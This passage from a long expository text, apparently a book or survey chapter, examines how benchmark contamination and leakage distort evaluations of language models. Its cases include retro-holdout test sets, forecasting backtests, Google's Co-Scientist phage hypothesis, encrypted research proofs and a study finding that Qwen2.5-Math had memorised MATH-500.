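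*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to how the new images had been matched to the old ones. The matching used "selection frequency", the share of annotators who agree that an image shows the object in its label. With few annotators per image, some poor images get a high frequency by luck, and this happens more often in a pool that contains many poor images. New and old images with the same measured frequency could therefore differ in quality. When Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Any twin set that relies on a noisy measure of difficulty has the same problem. GSM1k, for example, relied on an estimated number of steps.

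Models legitimately know more about the period just before their cutoff than about later months. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* tested five leading models on forecasts of real events whose outcomes all came after their cutoffs, and four of them still did significantly better on the older half. The paper proves that scores before and after a cutoff cannot, by themselves, measure a leak, because a model without a leak whose knowledge fades over time can produce exactly the same scores as a model with one. The evaluator therefore needs outside evidence of how a model without a leak would have scored.

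### Comparing with a clean model

A model that cannot have seen either set can supply that evidence. Suppose a suspect model and a clean one take an old public test and its new twin, with these invented scores:

| Model | Old test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 88% | 76% | 12 points |
| Clean | 60% | 56% | 4 points |

The clean model had no exposure to the old test, so its 4-point drop measures the difference in difficulty. If the harder questions also lowered the suspect model's score by 4 points, the other 8 points of its drop are the estimated effect of exposure to the old test. Assuming the four scores are independent, the margin of error on this estimate is about 5.5 points with 1,000 questions in each set, so some effect is likely. With 250 questions in each set, the margin is about 11 points, so the whole 8 points could be due to chance.

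The assumption that both models lose the same number of points is hard to check. The harder questions might instead reduce both models' odds of a right answer by the same factor. The clean model's odds fall from 60:40 to 56:44, a factor of 0.85. If the suspect model's odds fall by the same factor, its predicted score on the new test is 86%, and the estimated effect becomes 10 points.

A clean model that is too weak causes a worse error. If it solved 3% of the old questions and 2% of the new ones, the evaluator would attribute 11 points of the suspect model's 12-point drop to exposure, no matter how much harder the new questions were. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* demonstrated this by replacing a well-matched control with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which raised the estimated leak.

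Models that can't have trained on the benchmark are usually weak, because they have to be older than it. For GSM1k, the researchers used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored about the same on GSM8K and GSM1k, but models of that age can solve few such problems. The researchers also gave 14 people 15 minutes on each set. On average, people solved 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems were no harder, though a test with so few people could miss a modest difference.

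Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard. They call a twin set a retro-holdout if it passes four tests:

- Models older than the original benchmark score about the same on both sets.
- A language model trained to tell the sets apart does no better than chance.
- People cannot pick out the new question from a group of three.
- The new questions resemble one another in meaning about as much as the old ones do.

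Haimes and colleagues built a retro-holdout, a set of new questions meant to be indistinguishable from the originals, for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite people to repeat common misconceptions. A model trained to tell the two sets apart identified the source of 53.7% of questions, against 50% by chance, and people picked out the new question 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. Among 20 newer models, scores were up to 16 percentage points lower on the new questions. GPT-4, a commercial model that had shown little sign of a gap on GSM1k, scored 11 points lower. Haimes and colleagues also ran their checks on the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time, and found small but significant differences from GSM8K.

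The two sets could pass the tests and still differ in difficulty. The three older models' scores differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points between the sets, but for two of the models the uncertainty was 7 or 8 points, so the tests could have missed a substantial difference. Haimes and colleagues compare a weak model to a young pupil who scores the same on two exams because the easy questions are the same on both, although the hard questions on one are at university level. They tried to reduce this problem by giving the older models worked examples and letting them choose several answers.

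They also expected to revise a new set repeatedly until it passed, so a pass is less informative than one on a first attempt. The writers had to avoid misconceptions that TruthfulQA already covered. If the remaining misconceptions were less famous, newer models would do worse on the new questions even if the old ones had not leaked, while older models that knew neither kind would score the same on both.

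Human contestants can also serve as the clean reference. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME. To adjust for a change in difficulty, they found the human percentile that matched each model's 2025 score, then looked up the score at that percentile in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than this on the 2024 problems, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest. This method avoids the weakness of old models, but it assumes that changes in difficulty affect people and models equally.

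### Equal scores without a general ability

A model may do as well on new questions as on old ones because it trained on the old ones. In Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, Olmo 3 improved as much on the unseen murder mysteries as on those it had trained on, so an evaluator who used the unseen half as a twin set would have found no gap. New questions cannot remove a shared cause if they follow a pattern that the model has learned.

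Rewriting questions can also hide the effect of a leak. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored lower on original problems published after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones, but this drop was no longer clear on the rewritten problems.

They found the same contrast in questions based on physics and mathematics papers. When o4-mini wrote 1,643 multi-step questions from the papers' theorems, eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on papers from after their cutoffs. When the researchers instead blanked out terms in abstracts, models tended to do worse on papers from after their cutoffs, by 3.5 to 5.3 points in one comparison and 0.7 to 2.3 in another.

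To see why, *Test of Time* took 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo 2 and estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. The model had trained on all 40 papers, so the two rates differed because the fill-in-the-blank questions drew more on its memory of the text. *Test of Time* therefore warns against treating a steady score as proof that a model is uncontaminated. Newer papers may also have yielded easier questions, which would offset the effect of a real leak on scores.

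Recent models can also produce a smooth curve because they saw nearly all the test problems in training. *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of competitive programming problems, averaged each model's score over all problems released from a given year onwards, then moved the starting year forward. The scores of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro changed gradually, with no sudden drop. A model that had seen none of the problems would produce that result, but so would one that had seen nearly all of them, because removing the oldest would barely change the proportion it had seen. Averaging over several years also makes a drop harder to see if it affects only the newest problems.

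### Older versions of new problems

Even a question with a reliable date may not be new. The 2025 AIME took place on 6 and 12 February, and researchers still use its 30 problems as a test. *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, recommends them for models with training cutoffs before those dates and adds 33 problems from a February 2026 contest. But Balunovic and colleagues searched the web with OpenAI's Deep Research tool and found similar versions of 8 of the AIME problems and of one problem from the 2025 HMMT.

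The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. A question on the website Quora had already asked in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. The solution is short:

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56

Since b + 7 must divide 56 and b is greater than 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56. That makes b either 21 or 49, and the answer is their sum, 70. A model that had learned the Quora solution would only need to translate the notation and add two numbers.

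As with the MBPP exercises, the older problem, or the common stock of problems it belongs to, is a shared cause of the new question and the model's skill at answering it. No answer key leaked, and the contest's writers need not have seen the Quora page. The shared cause makes a correct answer weak evidence that the model could find the method by itself.

Balunovic and colleagues listed the older sources but kept the problems in the test. They judged that the problems did not affect the overall results, because most were easy. All eight are among the first ten of the fifteen problems in their AIME papers, which generally get harder towards the end. The judgement is sound for the best models. GPT-5 scored 95.0% overall, so even if it solved all eight every time, it scored about 93% on the other 22.

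The eight problems could matter more for weak models. GPT-4o scored 11.7%, the equivalent of 3.5 problems, and all of that could have come from the eight. But it might have solved the easy problems without help from older versions, so the total does not show whether they raised its score. The search also gives a minimum count, since it could not find older versions that exist only offline or are worded too differently.

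## Unpublished results and later events as targets, from 2024

The answer to a newly written question can already be online, as the AIME problem with a precursor on Quora showed. Some evaluators have therefore chosen unpublished results that only one laboratory knows, or events that have not happened yet. These answers are much harder to leak, but the ideas behind them may already have been published. The interpretation of the best-known case depends on whether its ideas had been.

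### Google's Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. cf-PICIs move between bacteria by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. O'Hare explains in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* that cf-PICIs build their own shells but have no tails. Any one kind of phage infects only a narrow range of bacteria, yet cf-PICIs occur in more than 200 species. After years of experiments, the team found that the shells can join to tails from different species of phage, which lets cf-PICIs enter different hosts.

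Penadés described the puzzle to Google's Co-Scientist in 2024, before the team had published its answer. Co-Scientist uses agents built on Gemini 2.0 to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the first was that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google replied that it did not. The story spread in 2025 under headlines such as the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*.

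A direct leak is unlikely, because the team had held back its results over a pending patent, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). It is less clear how much help the system had. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues' *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026) says it had "only minimal background information". According to Horizons, the system received the research question, an introduction written by the team and a list of references. Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a reposted New Scientist article, says it also received a paper the team had published in 2023, which described how this family of elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature".

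In 2023 the researchers thought cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the elements can also pick up tails floating outside cells. Co-Scientist therefore had to drop one restriction to get from the 2023 paper to the hidden target. The New Scientist article suggests Co-Scientist may simply have missed the restriction that had held the researchers back.

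Google and the Imperial team describe the match as independent. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that AI can be a "creative engine". According to the New Scientist article, the system had everything it needed and did not come up with an entirely new idea. Penadés partly agrees with both. He told the magazine that "everything was already published, but in different bits", but he also expects the tool to be game-changing. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge.

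The disagreement is mostly about which capability the match is supposed to show. The 2023 paper is a shared cause, because it led the team towards its discovery and also reached the system. Reading earlier papers is a legitimate part of research, so the match is some evidence that Co-Scientist can find a useful next step from a relevant paper. It is poor evidence that the system could have come up with tail-stealing by itself. It is fair to say that Co-Scientist worked "independently" of the unpublished experiments, but not of the team's ideas.

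The Imperial team ran one comparison, in which it put the question to other AI systems then on the market. None found the answer, and some failed even when given the paper that described it, so they were a weak baseline. The comparison suggests that Co-Scientist did something the others could not, but it doesn't show how much of the answer the background material contained.

To settle that, someone would have had to change the material and keep the system the same. Co-Scientist could have answered the question many times with the 2023 paper and many times without it, with judges scoring the answers without knowing which condition each came from. If the idea of stealing tails from diverse phages appeared equally often in both conditions, the paper was not responsible. Removing the paper from the prompt would not be enough, because the system could search the web and its underlying model may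 have trained on the paper. The condition without the paper would also need a filtered search and a model whose training ended before the paper appeared.

Such a model might have been too weak to be a fair test. It would have been more practical to give the same material to phage biologists outside the team and ask each for five ranked explanations. If most of them had put diverse tails first, the match would be evidence of little more than the system's ability to read the material as a specialist would. If almost none had, the match would be impressive regardless of what the 2023 paper contained.

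Even then, it would be one match on one question. Co-Scientist ranked the right hypothesis first of five, which is better than including it anywhere in the list. But to estimate a success rate, evaluators would need to test the system on many sealed questions and report every result, including failures.

Google's work on liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, used a target that nobody knew when its Co-Scientist system gave its answer. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat the disease, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked, but two of Co-Scientist's did. The results could not have leaked, because the experiments had not taken place. Chance is harder to exclude, because if exactly two of the five drugs work and the drugs are split at random into groups of two and three, both effective drugs land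 in the group of three in 3 out of 10 cases. A biologist quoted by New Scientist also objected that Co-Scientist's drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis, so the system may have drawn them from the literature.

### Predicting the results of unpublished experiments

Social science offers many more hidden results than one laboratory can. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as participants with various demographic profiles would after reading the experiment's materials. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions.

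GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. If GPT-4 had been reproducing published findings, it should have done worse on the unpublished ones.

This check rules out the possibility that GPT-4 learned the results themselves, but it does not rule out a shared cause. American attitudes shaped both the participants' answers and GPT-4's training text. Relying on that shared cause is legitimate if the goal is to predict a survey, but it is less reassuring if the goal is to learn whether the model would predict reactions to a kind of message that nobody has written about. Human forecasters did about as well as GPT-4 or somewhat worse, which suggests that general knowledge of how people respond accounts for much of the accuracy.

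BrainBench, a test by Luo and colleagues (2024), uses abstracts from 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each item pairs an original abstract with a version whose result has been changed so that it is wrong but still coherent. Language models chose the original 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for human experts.

These results were public by the time of the test, so Luo and colleagues had to check whether the models had memorised them. They compared how predictable each abstract was to a model with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A memorised text is much more predictable than its compressibility suggests. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the abstracts did not. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have circulated as preprints before the models' training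 ended.

The models may also have chosen the original abstract because the edited version read less naturally. But they did much worse when given only the sentences containing the results, without the background and methods. A clumsy edit should have been visible in those sentences too, so the models were probably using the rest of the abstract. They may still have been recognising which results are typical of such studies. That ability is useful, but it would fail on findings that surprise neuroscientists.

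### "Forecasting" events that are already past

Future events are the strictest kind of target that nobody knows, but an evaluator may have to wait months or years for them. Many researchers therefore use backtesting, where the model answers questions as of some past date and the evaluator immediately scores the answers against what happened next. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found several ways information about the outcome can reach the model.

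The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher included the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 the only answer that could already be known was "no". A model that knows when the test was made can deduce this without knowing anything about the queen's health.

The same thing happens with long deadlines. Suppose there are 100 questions of the form "Will this happen before 2036?", and five of the events happen by 2024. If a researcher collects the questions resolved by then, the set will contain five "yes" answers and no "no" answers. On that set, a forecaster who gave each event a sensible 20% chance would look badly wrong, and one who always said "yes" would look perfect.

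Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, at least 10% were trivial for a forecaster who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. Those shares are too small to produce an impressive score by themselves. If a model is otherwise right 70% of the time, getting all the trivial questions right raises its score by about 1 percentage point in the first dataset and 3 in the second. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

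Questions written afterwards from news reports are more seriously affected, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what did not. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. The dataset's creators had added altered questions with the opposite answers, but Paleka and colleagues found shortcuts that let even weak classifiers exceed 80% accuracy on its yes-or-no questions. They judged over 90% of its questions too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they acknowledge that this is subjective.

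An event can also remove questions from the set. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked about a company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, the right answer was zero, but few later articles would mention the company, so a program that writes questions from the news would probably never produce that question.

### Searches that reach past the date

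Most forecasting systems search the web, and a backtest has to restrict them to pages from before the chosen date. Search engines do this unreliably because site owners update pages without changing the publication date, and an old article may appear beside new comments or headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

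Removing pages that mention later events helps, but it also introduces a bias. Before it was updated to mention those events, a page may have contained misleading evidence. A forecaster at the time would have read that evidence and might have made a mistake, but the backtested system never receives it. The filter can therefore make the system look better than it is. Using copies of each page saved before the forecast date avoids this problem.

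Search results can leak information about the future even when every page is accurately dated, because later events influence which old pages the search engine ranks highly. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, and the results included an article on how the Electoral College works. That date became strongly associated with American politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous during the Covid-19 pandemic.

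These examples are only suggestive, because nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018 to see how it would have ranked the pages. A backtest can avoid the problem by using a search method that was not trained on later text, such as an older search model or a count of the words that a query and a page share. Either may be much worse at finding relevant pages, in which case the backtest would underestimate how well the system will forecast real events with a modern search engine.

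### Telling a model to forget

A model trained on data about later events may also produce the answer without searching. Evaluators sometimes tell it to reason as if it were still the chosen date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that these instructions fail because models cannot reliably identify when they learned a fact or when it became true.

A model's own statements about its cutoff are not a good check either. Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that it knew of no such meeting, consistent with its stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date and place, 15 November in San Francisco. This isn't conclusive evidence of later training data, because the press was already discussing a visit in October and GPT-4o may have guessed the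 date. But it shows that a model's denial of knowledge can depend on what it has been told about its cutoff.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* proposes a stricter procedure called TimeSPEC. It splits the model's reasoning into separate claims, looks for a dated source for each, and bases the final forecast only on claims with sources from before the chosen date. The paper reports little leakage and no great loss of accuracy. The method would catch a model that cites an election result from after that date, but it may not catch one that has memorised the result and uses it to select genuine earlier evidence, such as the polls that turned out to be right, because every claim would have a source from before the date.

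### Forecasts recorded before the event

An evaluator can largely avoid these problems by asking about events that have not happened yet, recording the answers and waiting for the outcomes. No outcome can leak because none exists when the answers are recorded. If the evaluator also publishes the full list of questions in advance and scores every one, no one can select questions according to how they turned out.

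A recorded forecast can still be accurate because the model copied other people's predictions. Many forecasting questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and often explain their reasoning. On Manifold Markets, for example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that finds the market price can copy it and match human accuracy without any forecasting ability of its own. To check for this, evaluators can record the market's probability when the model makes its forecast and test whether the model's forecast is more accurate.

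Future events are also often connected, so hundreds of questions may amount to only a few independent tests. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone in 2023 who is forecasting American politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election could go either way. Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers all depend on who wins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no), so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 50% for every question scores 0.25 whoever wins, while one who treats one candidate as certain to win scores either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5.

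The gambler is worse on average but will beat the honest forecaster half the time. If several gamblers enter and back different candidates, one of them will always finish first. As with Zenith's million guesses at fifteen sequences, a margin of error that treats the questions as independent would be far too small. (Different models also tend to make the same forecasting errors, so their agreement adds less evidence than it appears to.)

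Scores on live questions are not directly comparable with backtest scores, because events further ahead are harder to predict. A model may score worse in a live test than in a backtest because it no longer has access to leaked answers, or just because the events it must predict are further ahead.

### Physics up to 1911

Researchers can test whether an AI could have made a great discovery of the past by training a model only on text from before the discovery, since waiting for new results would not help. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

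Researchers already train models on text with known dates, especially in finance, where a model that has memorized share prices can appear to predict them. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, recommends setting a strict publication cutoff for each test period and filtering training data by the date a crawler collected it. The crawl date is often safer than the date printed on the page, because a page collected in 2015 cannot contain an edit from 2020.

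There are no crawl dates for 1911. A scanned book may carry the year of its first edition but include a preface from 1950, and a library may file a journal's entire run under the year it began. Later corrections can also replace the original record. Paleka and colleagues mention that the energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the figures investors saw at the time. Later stages of training can also introduce modern knowledge. A developer who wants a model to answer questions will usually train it on example conversations, which may have been written by modern people or models.

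Which texts survive from a period also depends on what later generations valued. Libraries and publishers have reproduced Einstein's early papers many times, while the work of physicists who pursued unsuccessful ideas is probably rarer in digital collections. A corpus of only authentic pre-1912 text could still give extra weight to the papers that led to relativity, much as the search engine did to Wuhan's virology institute.

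Asking the finished model about events after 1911 would reveal some leaks, but a good guess about politics is hard to tell from a leaked fact. A random event is a better test. In July 1917 the United States held a lottery to set the order in which men would be drafted, and the first of the 10,500 numbers drawn was 258. If the draw was fair, a model trained only on text from 1911 or earlier would have a 1 in 10,500 chance of naming that number. Failure to name it would prove little, since few texts contain the number and the training data might still include other texts from after 1911.

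A model with a clean 1911 corpus would still start with much of general relativity. Einstein had published the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, in 1907. Hermann Minkowski had united space and time in a single geometry in 1908, and the mathematics of curved spaces already existed. In 1911 Einstein used the equivalence principle to calculate that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. These papers would serve the same role as the 2023 phage paper did for Co-Scientist. They would be legitimate inputs, but a system that received them would be finishing Einstein's project from the starting point he chose.

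Scoring should therefore focus on what was still missing. A system could produce a vague statement that matter curves space by recombining published ideas, and a grader who knows the theory might read too much into it. The full theory predicts that starlight bends by about 1.7 arcseconds, roughly twice the 1911 figure. A system that derived this value from its own equations would have shown much more than one that suggested the right general idea. Mercury's orbit would be a weaker test, because astronomers already knew that it turned by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain, so a system could adjust its equations to fit.

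The questioner could also give the system cues, as happened with Clever Hans. Everyone who runs this test knows general relativity and could steer the system by showing interest in promising replies. Even the opening question is a hint, because physicists in 1911 had many puzzles, and a prompt about gravity directs the system to one that we know could be solved with the means of the time. A fairer test would fix all the prompts beforehand, cover several open puzzles, and count the system's failures as well as its successes. Even then, a failure might reflect a lack of training data, because far less text survives from before 1912 than modern models usually train on.

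### Proofs that nobody has posted

Some of these difficulties don't arise in mathematics, because experts can check a proof without comparing it with a hidden one. A different valid proof also counts, and a system is very unlikely to produce a correct argument of several pages by luck. The evaluator mainly has to make sure that the system did not get the proof from an existing source.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions that had come up in their own research. They knew the answers but had not published them, and kept them encrypted until 13 February 2026. An evaluator can distribute encrypted answers along with the questions, because nobody can read them without the key. Once the key is public, anyone can check that the answers already existed and that nobody changed them after reading the AI systems' attempts.

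AI developers and others had a week to work on the ten problems. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia, which pairs a program that writes proofs with one that checks them for errors, had the best result, solving six. Because the authors had posted no proofs, these successes are much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than a high score on an old contest would be.

*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) acknowledges that the first batch was an informal experiment, in which the organisers set no rules for how people should work on the problems and did not grade the solutions. A mathematician could therefore help a system, and once the questions were public, anyone could post a partial solution that another system might find on the web. The organisers designed the second batch as a formal benchmark, and created, tested and graded it themselves between March and June 2026.

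*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes the project as an independent assessment on "genuinely novel mathematics". The novelty applies to the proofs, but the methods may well be familiar, because a question from a mathematician's research can often be answered with techniques from that person's earlier papers, which the models may have read. Using those techniques is legitimate in mathematics, just as it was legitimate for Co-Scientist to read the 2023 paper. Another mathematician may also have proved an equivalent statement years ago in different terms, and the person who contributed the question might not know.

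### Open problems and forgotten papers

An open problem goes one step further in preventing leaks, because there is no proof to leak. But the compilers of a list of open problems may have missed an existing solution.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, runs a website that lists hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the problems that the site marked as "open". GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, but many readers took the announcement to mean that it had proved ten new theorems. Bloom pointed out that "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had shown that it could search the literature well enough to find papers that a specialist had missed, sometimes under different terminology.

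In that case the papers were easy to identify because GPT-5 cited them. A model might also reproduce an old proof from its training data without citing the source, and the result would look like a discovery. Mathematicians checking the proof for errors would have no reason to notice, since a reproduced proof is just as correct as a new one. They would need a separate literature search, preferably by specialists who know what the problem was called in other fields and earlier decades.

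Such a search cannot establish that no old proof exists, but finding none is stronger evidence when the problem is important. If hundreds of specialists have worked on a question for decades, someone would probably have found a published solution. A minor question that Erdős mentioned once may have been answered in passing in a paper about something else. Google DeepMind reports that its system AlphaEvolve, which improves candidate programs over many generations, helped the mathematician Terence Tao solve open Erdős problems. AlphaEvolve keeps the highest-scoring candidates at each stage, so its records can show a solution developing from weaker ones, which is evidence against recall that a finished proof cannot provide.

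## Random inputs and randomised answers, from 2024

Nobody can prove that a problem is missing from the literature, but a program can generate a problem from freshly drawn random numbers, so that no existing document contains the answer except by coincidence. Evaluators have used random draws for questions, answer keys and the model's internal state.

### Templates with random numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates. They replaced the names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range, and added conditions that keep the question sensible. For example, if a question divides sweets equally among children, the number of sweets must be a multiple of the number of children. A program then fills in the template and computes the answer. The researchers drew 50 versions of each question, making 50 test sets of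 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them.

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was on the high side of the 50 new scores, often by more than one standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. If each model were an independent coin toss, 21 or more would land on the high side about once in 2,200 times. But all 25 models took the same original questions, so if the numbers in those questions were slightly easier than a typical draw, most of the models would score higher on them. The differences between models are better evidence of contamination. Llama 3 8B scored about the same on the old and new numbers, while Gemma 2 9B scored noticeably lower on the new ones, and easier original numbers should have helped both models.

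Mirzadeh and colleagues also read the spread in scores across the 50 sets, more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, as a sign of fragile reasoning. Luck could produce a spread that large, since a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would show a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst sets.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) used only newly generated questions in *BeyondBench*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026. Their programs generate 44 kinds of task, from sums to Sudoku, and check each answer by computation. They put the number of possible instances at more than 10¹⁵ for every task. If a training corpus contains at most 10¹² of them, the chance that it contains a particular new one is at most 1 in 1,000.

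The arithmetic tasks pass this test easily, since there are about 2.6 × 10²⁶ lists of eight whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. The case for the puzzles is weaker. One task is to place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another. One passage in the paper gives the number of instances for this task only as "exceeding 10¹²", which makes the bound 1 and so rules nothing out, though a table in the same paper gives more than 10³⁰. Without extra constraints, the board sizes used, 4 to 12, give only nine different questions, and solutions to them are easy to find.

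Srivastava and colleagues seeded their random number generator with 42 in every experiment so that others could repeat the experiments. Models finished before the code came out could not have trained on its output, but a later developer can run the public code with seed 42 and get the same questions, so the draw is no longer independent of that developer's model.

GPT-5 scored 71.7% on the hardest group of tasks. The paper also reports that models scoring over 90% on benchmarks such as GSM8K score only about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks, and concludes that the older scores overstate reasoning ability. The tasks are hardly equivalent, since Sudoku and word problems need different skills. The comparison could measure memorisation only if the generated questions resembled the old ones as closely as GSM-Symbolic's do.

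### Fresh arithmetic for Qwen2.5

Generated questions helped to explain an odd result in reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a problem several times, a program rewards the attempts that reach the right final answer, and the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like those. Researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while Llama 3.1 8B gained little or nothing from the same training. Either Qwen was so good at mathematics that almost any training brought out its ability, or it had memorised the test.

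Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran the partial-prompt test in which Qwen recited more than half of MATH-500. They also tried Llama and five other tests. These are the shares of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (American school contests) | 42.2% | 0% |
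| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B received only the opening, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", but supplied the rest of the question word for word and correctly answered 7. Mathematical skill cannot produce that answer from the opening, which does not include 2²⁴.

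Wu and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning on arithmetic that nobody had written before. Their program, RandomCalculation, combines 1 to 20 operations on whole numbers up to 100 and on fractions, squares and cubes made from them. One five-step problem is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is about 8586.0004. Models rarely get all the decimals right, so the researchers gave partial credit. With a as the model's answer and b as the correct one, the reward is

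r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

(The original adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) In the example, 8586 earns almost the full reward and 8600 earns about half.

The researchers ran separate experiments with 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 problems for training and 300 for testing. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random or wrong rewards, it made small, unstable gains at best, and these faded on the longer problems. Inverting the rewards made its performance collapse.

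Training on noise therefore helped on the test that Qwen could recite but not on the one it had never seen. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the earlier gains and that strong mathematical ability does not. The first claim is more convincing than the second, because the two experiments also differed in the type of problem and the reward. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from learning the answer format. The untrained model scored much higher without the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message, and training largely raised its score with the template to that level. A cleaner comparison would keep the MATH problems and the original rewards and change only the numbers in the problems.

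The paper also explains how random rewards can help. The training algorithm discourages updates that move a word's probability outside 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. If a word already has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit has any effect, so random rewards raise the word's probability on average. For a word at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the increases and decreases roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore make a model surer of whatever it was already sure of. This raises the score if the model was sure of its answers because it had memorised them, but also if it was sure because it could work them out.

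### Learning the template

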